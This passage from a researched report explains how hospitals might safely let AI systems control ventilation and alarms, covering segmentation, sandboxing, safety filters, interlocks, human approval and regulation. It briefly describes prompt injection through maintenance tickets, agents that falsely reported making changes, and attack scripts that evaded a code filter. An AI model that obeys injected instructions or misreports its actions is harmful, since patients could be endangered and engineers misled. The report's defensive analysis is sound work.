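After the repair, the AI server can reach three machines instead of one, even though only 5 of the 20 possible connections are open. If the same contractor also looked after the central station and added it to the VPN, 9 of the 20 connections would be open and the AI server could reach all four machines, as on the flat network. Someone checking the separation therefore has to follow the paths from machine to machine, because counting the rules can make the network look better divided than it is.

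The hospital could avoid this side effect and still support the fan by having the technician log in to a jump host in the buffer network. The jump host could open a session to the building server only during the agreed repair window. As long as the AI server can't contact the jump host, it can still reach only one machine. NCSC similarly recommends one shared entrance for all suppliers rather than a separate VPN for each. It warns that on a flat equipment network, a contractor with VPN access to one device could also reach all the others.

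The example holds only if the diagram is complete. A modem that a supplier installed years ago, or a laptop connected to two networks at once, would add a path that the diagram doesn't show.

### Isolating the agent's own software

Segmentation limits which machines an AI server can contact, but not what an agent does on the server or with the tools it already has. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts research on this problem by which boundary fails first: the agent's boundary with its user, its tools, the execution of its actions or other agents, or the whole system's boundary with its surroundings.

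Boundaries for tools and execution matter most for equipment, as the hospital's ward assistant shows. Even with a read-only connector, the assistant might send commands by running code on a computer that can contact the controllers. The hospital can prevent this, whatever code the assistant writes, by running it in a sandbox with no network access of its own. A small separate program outside the sandbox would hold the gateway's password and accept only two requests, one to read a ward's temperature and one to propose a new setpoint.

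The survey describes a broader move in this direction, which it calls separating the "brain" from the "hands". Jing and colleagues argue that the system's structure should enforce such boundaries, because instructions in a prompt are not enough. The gap between proposing an action and executing it gives other software or a person a chance to delay or block the action.

Checking each action separately can still miss a harmful sequence. A program that approved requests one at a time would have allowed the two changes that together reversed the isolation room's airflow. Agents that work together can also pass a malicious ticket's instruction to one another as an ordinary message. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle* classifies these failures and the defences proposed against them, but does not establish how much risk isolation removes.

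### Why separation is difficult in hospitals

Before anyone can write rules for separating the network, the hospital has to find its old equipment, which can be difficult. Scanning software that sends test messages to every device can knock an old controller offline, so CISA advises caution and describes listening to existing traffic as the usual method. Listening may miss a device that rarely sends anything. The engineer may then leave that device out of the rules and cut it off, or write a broader rule to avoid doing so.

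NCSC regards equipment that no longer gets security updates as untrusted. It advises owners to isolate such equipment, put a modern gateway or jump host in front of it, and set a date for replacing it. Segmentation is meant to be temporary protection, but a hospital whose ventilation controller from 2013 still works could easily rely on it for another decade.

Fixed network zones are hard to apply to equipment that moves. A patient monitor may travel with its patient from intensive care to a scanner and then to a ward. If the rules depend on the wall socket or the wireless access point, the monitor may lose contact with its central station on the way. Rules tied to the monitor's identity can still apply when it moves, but someone has to keep the list of monitors current, and one borrowed at short notice may not be on it. Wireless signals also pass through the hospital's walls, so an outsider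 may be able to intercept data or insert false messages if the network is poorly secured.

CISA recommends designing each network zone to keep working without outside networks. For patient monitors, this would mean keeping the bedside devices, the central station and any server they need in one zone. Alarms would then still reach the central station if the hospital cut every connection to its office network, and clinicians wouldn't have to wait for a network administrator to restore them. An AI system could receive a copy of the readings, so a delay in the copy would not delay the alarm.

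Alarms sent to nurses' phones are harder to isolate because they usually have to leave that zone. An AI filter on the only path to the phones is part of the alarm system, so disconnecting it during a security incident would also stop alarms from reaching the phones. The hospital would need a second path that bypasses the filter, or enough staff to watch the central station.

Staff may also need emergency access that bypasses the usual controls. CISA calls this access "non-negotiable" in operational technology and suggests short-lived, strictly audited "break-glass" accounts. NCSC wants any attempt to use one to trigger the security team's highest-level alarm. The hospital should also keep the passwords for these accounts where no AI agent can read them.

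Suppliers often need access at short notice, and the hospital may not know the person logging in. NCSC recommends turning on a supplier's access only when it is needed. It also warns that security teams sometimes switch off monitoring rules during maintenance to avoid false alarms, which gives intruders an opportunity to act. An AI product that needs a permanent cloud connection fits badly with temporary access, and the best time for the hospital to negotiate this with the supplier is before it buys the product.

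### Evidence from hospitals and tests

CISA and NCSC both describe segmentation as among the most effective controls, but neither supports its advice with measurements showing fewer break-ins or less harm. The case for segmentation rests mostly on reasoning like that in the five-machine example, which is persuasive about what a correctly configured firewall blocks but can't show how often real firewalls are configured correctly.

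Two American inspections suggest that hospitals often separate equipment on their networks but leave gaps. *Inspection of Information Security at the Battle Creek Healthcare System in Michigan* (2025), by the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general, found deficient segmentation around medical devices and other special-purpose systems. It also found that the reports staff used to track repairs omitted 25 vulnerabilities on seven biomedical devices. The reporting process had removed them unfixed, so staff had no way of knowing that the devices still needed work.

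A year later, VA OIG's *Inspection of Information Security at the VA Saginaw Healthcare System in Michigan* (2026) reported a similar gap. Some networked medical devices were on virtual networks that lacked access control lists, the rules that determine which traffic may enter or leave. Without these rules, other machines could still contact the devices even if a diagram of the virtual networks looked correct. Staff had also not scanned every network segment for vulnerabilities or consistently verified the identity of suppliers and contractors before giving them access.

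Both hospitals later corrected the segmentation problems. The inspector general had chosen these hospitals because the department's annual security audit had not covered them recently or at all, so the findings are weak evidence of how common such gaps are elsewhere. The inspectors did not test whether better segmentation would have stopped an attack.

In Booz Allen's laboratory test, firewalls and network segmentation stopped some of the AI agents' actions but not others. This result is more relevant to a hospital, but it doesn't include a rate that a hospital could apply to its own network. A useful follow-up would run the same agents against the same equipment with and without segmentation.

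Segmentation also gives a hospital more choices after it discovers an intruder. The NCSC notes that the owner of a site with an undivided network can do little except cut all outside connections, much as some English hospitals disconnected working equipment during WannaCry. In a well-divided network, the hospital could cut off one compromised AI supplier and keep the others connected. With a one-way gateway, it could isolate the whole building zone and still receive temperature readings. The hospital has to test these disconnections in advance, because disconnecting a system that a ward depends on can cause harm.

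### What separation can't stop

A firewall can't protect a hospital's ventilation from a harmful command that the firewall's rules permit. If the hospital lets an AI optimiser change an isolation room's airflow, a request to halve the airflow uses the same path and protocol as a request to raise it. To block the harmful request, the hospital would also have to limit the airflow values that the optimiser can set.

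Separation also can't help if people are wrong about which machines are separated. The AI companies whose misconfigured tests reached real systems made this mistake, and a hospital could too. After every change to the network, an engineer could check from the AI server which machines respond. This would be better evidence than the network diagram, but the engineer would have to check old equipment carefully to avoid causing an outage.

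Data allowed across a network boundary can carry an attack. For example, an alarm comment or maintenance ticket in the analytics store may contain an instruction that a language model follows. USB drives bypass the boundary, so CISA recommends strict controls on removable media as part of segmentation.

An AI system's false output can still affect separated equipment if staff act on it. CISA warns that an invented but plausible answer could lead operators to create unsafe conditions. Suppose the AI server can contact only the analytics store, but wrongly reports that the isolation room is empty and its air has been cleared. An engineer reads this and lowers the airflow from her own console, and the building server accepts the command because she is authorised to send it.

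## Limits, interlocks and human approval for AI commands

A hospital that lets an AI optimiser change its fan settings can still control which settings take effect by putting limits in the ventilation controller or in a small program in front of it. The limits work the same way whether the AI has made a mistake, followed a hidden instruction or been taken over by an intruder.

Few AI projects for buildings seem to have limits on the AI's commands. Neubauer and colleagues list three things a language model would need before it could do more than advise: a program that enforces limits on the model's commands, a fixed fallback controller and an independent watchdog on the sensors. They found none of these in current prototypes.

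### Finding the unsafe commands

Engineers need to know which commands could do harm before they can write limits. One method for identifying them is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which is widely used in aviation and other high-risk fields. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) summarises STPA as moving from losses to hazards, then unsafe control actions, and finally the constraints that prevent them. For the isolation room, one loss would be a visitor in the corridor catching tuberculosis. The hazards include air flowing out of the room and too little fresh air diluting the particles inside.

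*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes how analysts check whether each command could cause a hazard if it is not given, if it is given, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon. The table applies these checks to an optimiser that sets the isolation room's airflow.

| Question | Unsafe case | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
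| Absent | The optimiser doesn't raise the airflow when an infectious patient arrives | The controller returns to full airflow by itself unless staff have confirmed that the room is empty |
| Given | The optimiser cuts extraction below supply | The controller refuses any setting that doesn't extract more air than it supplies |
| Wrong time or order | The optimiser lowers the airflow before the air has cleared | The controller keeps the full rate until the clearing time has passed |
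| Wrong duration | A reduction for a short repair never ends | Every reduction expires after 30 minutes |

The first row is easy to overlook. A limit on commands has no effect when no command arrives, so the controller needs its own safe default.

An STPA table is only as complete as the knowledge of the people who fill it in. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests in which Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind and the building-controls company Trane let an AI system run two cooling plants. The facility managers could easily judge whether a situation broke a rule but found it very difficult to list every rule in advance. Some of the rules they wrote conflicted, leaving the AI system with no permitted action.

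*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to AI agents and turns its results into four lists of actions: those the agent must not take, those it must take, those it may take without asking, and those a person must confirm. For the ward assistant, the hospital could block any change to an isolation room, require a message to the ward's staff after every change, permit temperatures between 20 and 24 °C, and require an engineer's confirmation for anything else. Software outside the agent should enforce the lists, so that the agent can't bypass them.

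Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a formal model of a calendar agent. Without the rules, a checking program quickly found ways for private appointments to leak into emails. With the rules, it found none within the limited number of steps it searched. They had not yet built the software to enforce such rules on a running agent.

The tools used to analyse an AI system's hazards can also fail. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to a language-model tool for hazard analysis and finds unsafe cases such as unlogged calls to the model and reports released with unresolved errors. A hospital that uses AI to help write its table of unsafe commands would face the same problems.

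### Limits on single commands

A permitted-command list names the settings an AI system may change and blocks all other commands. For each setting, engineers can also limit the range of values and how fast the value may change. If a ward's temperature setpoint can rise by only 1 °C an hour, an AI system needs four hours to raise it from 22 to 26 °C, which gives nurses time to notice that something is wrong.

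A time-out guards against the AI system failing. Controllers normally keep the last setpoint they received, so a crash overnight could leave an unusual setting in force until morning. If each AI command expires after 15 minutes unless the AI system renews it, the controller returns to its ordinary schedule even if nobody notices the crash.

Laboratories have built such limits for language models that operate machinery. *APEXA* (2026) describes an agent that can move motors at a synchrotron, a large machine that produces intense X-rays. Fixed code checks each motor command against the limit switches and the permitted range, checks the movement's speed, duration and size, and flags any movement that covers more than half the range. These checks run on the server that controls the hardware, outside the model and its prompt. The tests used four models from three companies to confirm that the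 checks held whichever model gave the commands.

*APEXA* also handles a fault that resembles the false reports in Joo and Kim's tests, where agents claimed changes they hadn't made. The service that connects the agent to its model can silently lose a tool call. When that happens, *APEXA*'s code sends the agent a message that it has no result and makes it try again, so the agent can't continue as if the command had worked.

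Limits on a machine don't guarantee that it produces the right result. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an agent that runs a coating machine within limits enforced by the server. The limits contain no model of the coating process, so the researchers judge the finished mirrors separately. Similarly, a controller can keep every hospital fan within its permitted speed range while a ward stays too hot.

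Nobody has yet tried to break the coating machine's limits. The paper contrasts this with a filter for AI-written control code in a physics laboratory, whose developers ran 1,932 attack scripts against it. They found that attackers could evade the part that inspects code before it runs. The filter approved all 631 legitimate scripts they submitted. A hospital should run both kinds of test, because staff will probably look for a way around a filter that keeps refusing ordinary requests.

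For a station's screens, an operator could let the AI system choose only from approved messages and have a separate program check each platform number against the signalling system's record before the screen changes. Numerical ranges would do little to catch a wrong platform, since 4 and 5 are both valid numbers. For patient monitors, the simplest limit is to give the AI system no write access to alarm settings. A hospital that allows some access could require a clinician to approve any change that would make an alarm less likely to sound.

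### Interlocks

In the isolation room, an independent interlock could be as simple as a mechanical stop that prevents the extraction damper from closing completely. A separate pressure switch wired directly to the fan could run it at full speed whenever the room lost its low pressure. Neither device would need a network connection, so an intruder on the building server couldn't switch either one off from there.

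Because it is independent, an interlock also can't respond to circumstances its designer didn't foresee. Running the extraction fan at full speed is normally safe for an isolation room, but could be wrong if there is smoke. The fire system therefore needs priority over the pressure switch, and engineers have to test the two together. A room that protects a patient with a weak immune system needs air to flow outwards, so using the isolation room's interlock there would endanger the patient.

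### The runtime safety filter

The effect of a command often depends on what the equipment is already doing. A runtime safety filter therefore predicts the result of each command before letting it through:

applied command = *u*(AI) if *f*(*x*, *u*(AI)) is in *S*; otherwise *u*(safe)

Here *x* is the current state of the room, *u*(AI) is the AI system's command, *f* is a model that predicts the next state, *S* is the set of safe states, and *u*(safe) is a command that engineers have checked in advance.

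The isolation room from the earlier example has a volume of 40 cubic metres. Its fans normally supply 500 cubic metres of air an hour and extract 600. Suppose the local controller rejects any command that would give fewer than 12 air changes an hour, which is 480 cubic metres. If the optimiser sends a command to halve both flows, the controller rejects it and keeps the normal setting.

That rule alone would allow the earlier case, in which two small changes together reverse the airflow. The safe set needs a second condition, such as requiring extraction to exceed supply by at least 30 cubic metres an hour. Air changes in the table are calculated from the smaller of the two flows.

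| Command | Supply | Extraction | Air changes per hour | Extraction minus supply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve both flows | 250 | 300 | 6.25 | 50 | Refused |
| Cut extraction by 10% | 500 | 540 | 12.5 | 40 | Applied |
| Then raise supply by 10% | 550 | 540 | 13.5 | −10 | Refused |

The filter allows the cut in extraction and blocks the rise in supply that follows it. If the rise had come first, the filter would have allowed it and blocked the cut. The commands came from two different AI systems, but the filter doesn't need that information.

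Returning to the normal setting would leave a patient who feels warm without any extra cool air. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes filters that stay as close as possible to the requested command. Such a filter might raise the air supply to 510, the highest value that keeps the required difference, giving the patient a little more air.

Hobbs and colleagues also distinguish a state that breaks no rule yet from one that is safe. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything, but no driver could stop it in time. Likewise, if the room's air supply is falling by 5 cubic metres an hour every second and the fan takes four seconds to respond, the supply will drop by another 20 before it recovers, so the filter has to act when the supply reaches 500. If it waited until 480, the room would fall below 12 air changes an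 hour.

Engineers can check a filter without understanding the AI system behind it, so the check doesn't get harder as the AI system grows more complex. Hobbs and colleagues note that nobody has to repeat the check when the AI system changes, which would help a hospital whose supplier updates its model without telling customers. But the hospital still needs a good model, because one that keeps proposing unsafe settings would leave the room on its fallback most of the time and be of little use.

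*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the Simplex arrangement, which predates today's AI and was originally devised for testing complicated new controllers on safety-critical equipment. It combines a high-performance controller, a simpler safe controller and a monitor that determines when to switch between them. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that a monitor that only raises an alarm would not be enough, because the system also needs a backup that can take over.

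Language models for ventilation are starting to have such backups, at least in simulation. In *ThermoLLM* (2026), a model plans heating and cooling setpoints for five zones every 15 minutes. If its answer is invalid or the connection to it fails, a rule-based controller takes over at once, within fixed bounds. The system doesn't prompt the model for a correction, which avoids a delay. However, the model can still produce a bad plan that is valid.

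*Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks combinations of commands. Language models propose defences for a network under attack, and a fixed program then chooses from a catalogue of ten permitted actions, rejecting any that conflict or need too much computing power. The paper reports no conflicts in runs of 500 and 1,000 decisions, but this result depends on the program's list of conflicts being complete. That list covers network defences, so a hospital would have to write its own for its fans and dampers.

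### When the model or the sensor is wrong

A safety filter's guarantee holds only if its model of the room is accurate. Suppose dust has clogged the air filters, and a fan speed that should supply 500 cubic metres an hour supplies only 450. The safety filter predicts 12.5 air changes an hour and approves the command, but the room gets 11.25. Hobbs and colleagues state that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system differs significantly from it.

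Engineers can allow for a known amount of error. If the real flow might be 10% lower than predicted, the filter must require a predicted supply of at least 533 cubic metres an hour (480 divided by 0.9). The room's normal setting of 500 would then fail, so the hospital would have to run the fans harder all the time or measure the airflow directly.

Sensors also introduce errors. A flow sensor that reads 10% too high shows 500 when the supply is about 455. In the Google and Trane tests, temperature readings drifted over time and then jumped when someone recalibrated the sensors. The AI system learned to allow for some of this error, but a filter with fixed thresholds would not, so its sensors may need more frequent calibration than those of the AI system it supervises.

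*Towards Safe World Models* warns that one false reading can mislead both the AI system and the filter if they share a sensor. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that faults in shared power, memory or scheduling can disable an AI system together with its safeguards. It recommends checking that readings are recent, that some corrective action is still possible, and that the filter has a fallback if its calculation fails.

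Deliberate falsification is harder to allow for than random error. If a monitor misses a known share of dangerous states at random, engineers can calculate a limit on the risk. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which studies AI control of mobile phone networks, shows that this calculation fails when an attacker controls the measurements. The attacker can make two different histories produce identical readings, and a monitor that relies only on those readings cannot distinguish the real history from the false one. For the isolation room, the hospital would need a second pressure sensor that the attacker can't reach, or a person to check the airflow with smoke, because improving the filter's software would not help.

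### Google's cooling controls and later tests

The best-known example of AI directly controlling cooling equipment dates from 2018. Google had used AI since 2016 to recommend settings to its data centre operators, who told the company that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system that replaced this manual work. Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use and sent the best permitted action back to the data centre.

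Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. Two apply before a command takes effect: the AI system discards actions it has low confidence in, and both the AI system and the local controller check the chosen action against their own limits. While the system runs, it stays in constant communication with the plant and is monitored continuously for broken limits. The other four safeguards deal with failure. If the AI system breaks a limit, the plant switches automatically to a neutral state. The switch is gradual to avoid sudden changes, ordinary rules can take over from the AI system, and a person can always override the AI system.

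The second check matters most for a hospital. The data centre's own controller compared each command with limits stored locally, so a fault or intrusion in the cloud alone could not remove them. Google also restricted the system to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, and accepted smaller savings as a result.

Gamble and Gao reported average energy savings of about 30% after some months of operation. They published this in a company blog post and didn't say how often the safeguards had to act. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that an earlier claim, that Google's 2016 recommendations cut cooling energy by 40%, drew criticism for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

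The later tests with Trane are better documented. They took place at two cooling plants, one serving buildings on a university campus and the other a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At each site, the AI system and Trane's ordinary controller alternated daily for three months. Luo and colleagues reported savings of 9% and 13%. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes, this evidence comes from two field experiments rather than lasting, widespread use.

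The AI system in those tests had to obey 59 limits on its commands and 24 on future sensor readings. It could guarantee that it met the command limits by never sending a forbidden command. It could only predict whether a command would break the sensor limits, and the project accepted small violations of them. Trane's controller also broke some of the sensor limits, partly because people had set them too tightly.

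Pressure in an isolation room is a sensor reading, so a hospital can only predict how it will change when someone props the door open, even though it can guarantee that an AI system never commands too little airflow. This is a strong reason to add a separate switch that responds to the measured pressure, regardless of what the AI system and its filter have predicted.

More recent data-centre research has produced new methods faster than field evidence. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites savings of 14–21% at a working data centre in 2025. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey, describes work in which training on examples, combined with a program that corrected the AI system's actions afterwards, prevented far more overheating than penalties during training did. The survey still concludes that evidence from deployment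 lags behind the algorithms. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) likewise describes learned control in large working data centres as at an early stage.

### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose a room has a safety filter and a backup controller, and each fails 1 time in 100 when needed. If their failures are independent, both fail together 1 time in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). The room is much less protected than this calculation suggests if one fault can disable both.

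Now suppose that 10% of each one's failures come from a shared cause, such as a power cut or a faulty update. With *p* for the failure rate of each safeguard and *β* for the shared portion, the chance that both fail is

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.00108

That is about 1 in 925. Nearly all of the risk comes from the first term, the shared part.

| Design | Chance that all safeguards fail |
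|---|---|
| Two safeguards, nothing shared | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two safeguards, 10% of failures shared | About 1 in 925 |
| Three safeguards, 10% of failures shared by all three | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Two safeguards, 1% of failures shared | About 1 in 5,050 |

Adding a third similar safeguard helps very little compared with reducing what the first two have in common. The hospital might get more protection from moving the backup controller to a separate power supply than from buying another filter. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes the related point that duplicate computers remain vulnerable to shared design faults, so a backup should use a different method or a different kind of sensor. The CrowdStrike outage, in which one update stopped millions of computers, is an example of a shared fault.

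The 10% in this example is an assumption, and few hospitals would have enough failures to measure the real one. The calculation also doesn't account for an attacker, who may disable both safeguards on purpose.

IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety, sorts safety functions into four integrity levels. For a function that the equipment rarely needs, level 2 allows between 1 failure in 100 and 1 in 1,000 requests, and level 3 between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The pair of safeguards would appear to reach level 3 if a designer ignored shared failures, but counting them raises the failure rate to 1 in 925, which would meet only level 2. For any level, the standard also requires evidence of how engineers designed and tested the function.

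That kind of evidence is hard to produce for a neural network because nobody wrote down its behaviour as a set of rules. In 2024, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469. It covers both using AI inside a safety function and using ordinary safety functions to protect equipment that AI controls. The second arrangement is easier to justify for an isolation room, because engineers can examine a simple program that enforces 12 air changes without having to certify the optimiser. CISA and its partners warn that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical equipment requires.

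### What a person's approval can add

If a person has to approve each command, approval can quickly become routine. An AI system that decides every five minutes, as Google's did, would produce 288 requests a day. If an engineer spent 30 seconds on each, approvals would take 2.4 hours a day. Luo and colleagues' system could set up to 12 values in a single decision, and 30 seconds is not long to judge how they interact.

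People who see many harmless requests tend to stop reading them. Doshi and colleagues describe this as habituation and cite research on fatigue from frequent security warnings. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, the engineer would approve good ones for about three and a half days, on average, before a harmful one arrived. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it, would make that request easier to miss. This evidence does not show how often engineers would approve a harmful setpoint. The nurses in Malawi who began to ignore their monitors are a related case, but they were responding to alarms rather than approving commands.

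Some failures also leave too little time for a person to intervene. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness during a turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, noticed the danger in time but could only tell him over the radio to recover, which he did three times. An automatic system took over at the third call, levelled the wings and pulled up.

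A ventilation fault leaves more time to respond than a falling aircraft does, but not always enough for a person to prevent harm. If the airflow in the isolation room reversed as in the table, and nobody began to investigate for 18 minutes, as in OpenAI's chatbot incident, about 3 cubic metres of infectious air would enter the corridor. An independent pressure switch could respond in seconds. Staff have much longer to react to a wrong ward temperature.

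Approval is more useful for infrequent decisions that depend on facts the AI system doesn't have. For example, an engineer may know that a patient will arrive in an hour in a room that hospital records list as empty. Doshi and colleagues recommend asking people only when a decision could lead to a real loss. The request should show the current and proposed settings, the rooms affected, and a reading that didn't pass through the AI system. It should also expire, because a change that was safe at 2 p.m. may be dangerous at 3 p.m. If nobody answers, the equipment should stay under its ordinary controls.

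CISA and its partners hold people responsible for functional safety, whatever tools those people use. They consider language models unreliable and therefore conclude that the models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology.

Some uses of a language model near the equipment are still possible. A model could propose 22 °C for a ward, and a fixed program could approve the change only if the isolation room would still get the air it needs. Neubauer and colleagues consider a similar arrangement the most credible near-term path, with a language model recommending setpoints and a physics-based model approving them. None of the 66 studies they reviewed gave a language model unsupervised control over commands with direct safety implications.

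Newer models probably make fewer mistakes than the ones in those studies, or even those available when the guidance appeared in December 2025. But a hospital would still need to show that mistakes are rare enough, including under conditions that are new to the model, and show it again after each update. A fixed limit of 12 air changes avoids that problem with few drawbacks.

### Testing in stages

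CISA and its partners advise owners to test AI first on equipment built for the purpose, then on more realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then on equipment in use. *LC-Opt* (2025) sets out a similar plan for cooling data centres. The AI system first trains in a simulation, where engineers also develop its safety limits. It then runs a small physical test rig. In the third stage, called shadow mode, it receives live readings from a real data centre and calculates commands, but the software only records them to compare with the existing controller's. Finally, it controls a less important part of the plant under supervision. This is only a plan, so it isn't evidence that the four stages catch most problems.

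Shadow mode is safe and inexpensive, but it can't show how a room would respond to commands that nobody carries out. Luo and colleagues had a related problem with historical data. The ordinary controller had nearly always chosen the same settings, so their model learned to predict energy use without taking the settings into account. Its predictions looked accurate but didn't capture how its commands would change energy use. The team then wrote tests based on engineering knowledge, such as checking whether a small change in chilled-water temperature altered the predicted energy use as expected.

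A hospital could test its safeguards in an empty isolation room before letting the AI system control an occupied one. Engineers would send commands outside the limits, disconnect a sensor, feed in an old reading and cut the link to the AI server. They would need to measure the airflow with separate instruments, because the building server's display might depend on the disconnected sensor.

### Logging, shutdown and drills

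A useful log records the command the AI system proposed, the command the equipment received and the reason for any difference. *ThermoLLM* records the source of each action, which lets its developers calculate how often the fallback took over. If that rate rose from 1% in spring to 8% in autumn, the AI system might be drifting, even if no room had yet left its safe range. The log should also name the model's version, since *Who Analyses the Analyser?* found that a tool could attribute its results to the wrong version.

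CISA and its partners suggest deciding in advance how far an AI system's performance can fall before ordinary control resumes. Someone must also be able to shut the AI system down at any time without relying on the system itself to respond. A switch in the building controller that rejects all AI commands is better for this than a stop button in the AI system's software, because that software may be what has failed.

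Switching off the AI system doesn't undo its last commands, so the hospital also needs a record of safe settings, kept where the AI system can't change it, and a procedure for restoring them. The procedure should usually restore them gradually, as in Google's design, because several large fans starting together could disturb the air pressure in neighbouring rooms. After an intrusion, engineers should confirm that the stored settings and the controllers' programs are unaltered before relying on either.

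These safeguards depend on staff who can still run the equipment without AI. CISA and its partners ask owners to include AI failures in their existing safety and incident procedures. In a drill, the hospital might switch off the optimiser on a weekday and ask the engineer on duty to restore the safe settings from the console, then check with a smoke trail that air still flows into the isolation room. Timing the drill would show how long the ward depends on its interlocks alone. The drill is worth repeating at night, when fewer engineers are on site and the person who knows the system best may be off duty.

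## Laws, standards and responsibility

No single law covers everything between an AI system and the hospital fan it controls. Some laws apply to the maker of a product and others to the organisation that runs it, while much of the advice about AI in operational technology (OT) is voluntary.

Suppose a hospital buys one AI assistant, and an integrator connects it to the building management system and the patient monitors. The assistant changes ward temperatures when nurses ask and filters monitor alarms before they reach nurses' phones. The legal duties differ between these two jobs, and between the United States and the European Union.

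### The hospital in the United States

The patient monitors' manufacturer has the most specific duties. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers "cyber devices", medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. FDA explains that a company applying to sell one must show that it meets the section's security requirements. Blue Goat Cyber's *FDA premarket cybersecurity* lists these as a plan for handling flaws found after sale, processes for securing and updating the device, and an inventory of its software components. Manufacturers must fix critical flaws as soon as possible and other unacceptable flaws on a regular schedule.

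FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), which replaced a June 2025 version in February, describes what the agency would like to see in an application. Its recommendations are non-binding, as Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) notes, but a maker that ignores them must still satisfy the law another way. Makers may also face claims after a sale. Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) links the device rules to the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from companies that deceived it to get paid.

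The AI vendor's duties depend on the purpose it sells the software for. Software that analyses a patient monitor's signals to decide which alarms reach a nurse would normally count as a medical device, so section 524B probably applies to it. Changing a ward's temperature for comfort has no medical purpose, so that function falls outside FDA's device rules even if the same model also filters alarms.

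Integrators who connect building controls have few federal cybersecurity duties, so their obligations depend mostly on their contract with the hospital. But an integrator that significantly changes how a monitor performs, instead of just connecting it, could count as a manufacturer.

The health privacy law HIPAA requires the hospital to protect patient data, which does not include the airflow in an isolation room. If a medical device may have caused a death, the hospital must report it to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. It must also report serious injuries to the manufacturer. A fan controller is usually not a medical device, so these reporting rules would not cover it.

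A faster reporting duty is close but not yet in force. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) would give covered organisations 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA sent its final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the rule's expected effective date. The 2024 proposal covered hospitals with 100 or more beds, but the final version could differ.

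In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners advise owners to agree on roles with the AI manufacturer, the OT supplier and any integrator. This advice is sound but not legally binding. The table shows how much a contract would have to settle for this hospital.

| Task | Party best placed to do it | Specific federal duty |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a flaw in the monitor's software | Monitor maker | Section 524B, for newer devices |
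| Tell the hospital that the AI model has changed | AI vendor | None for the temperature job |
| Show which equipment the new connection can reach | Integrator | None |
| Set the isolation room's minimum airflow | Hospital | Health-facility rules apply whatever software runs the fans |
| Disclose that an agent changed a setting without permission | Whoever finds out first | CIRCIA may require the hospital to report once it is in force |

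### The same hospital in the European Union

In the EU, the NIS2 Directive, which member states implement through national laws, requires medium-sized and large healthcare providers to manage risks to the networks and systems they use to provide their services, including risks from suppliers. After a significant incident, they must give an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. If an intruder tampered with a fan and a ward had to close, the hospital would probably have to report it even if no patient records leaked.

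The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of connected products to design them securely and fix flaws during a support period that normally lasts at least five years. The Act excludes medical devices, because they have their own EU rules, as well as cars and certified aircraft equipment. It therefore covers a hospital's ventilation controller but not its patient monitors. The support period may end long before the controller wears out. An AI model that a vendor offers only as an online service is mostly outside the Act, unless a product needs that service to perform one of its functions.

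Most duties in the EU AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if an outside body must assess the device, as is probably the case for the alarm filter. The high-risk category also includes safety components used to manage critical infrastructure, but only for digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Hospital ventilation does not clearly fit any of these.

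The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. The amendment moved the start date of the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027 and for those built into regulated products to August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. FEDIL, a Luxembourg industry federation, lists critical infrastructure among the stand-alone high-risk uses.

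| Date | EU duties that start |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: manufacturers report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe incidents |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: stand-alone high-risk uses, including critical infrastructure |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: most other duties, for newly sold products |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices |

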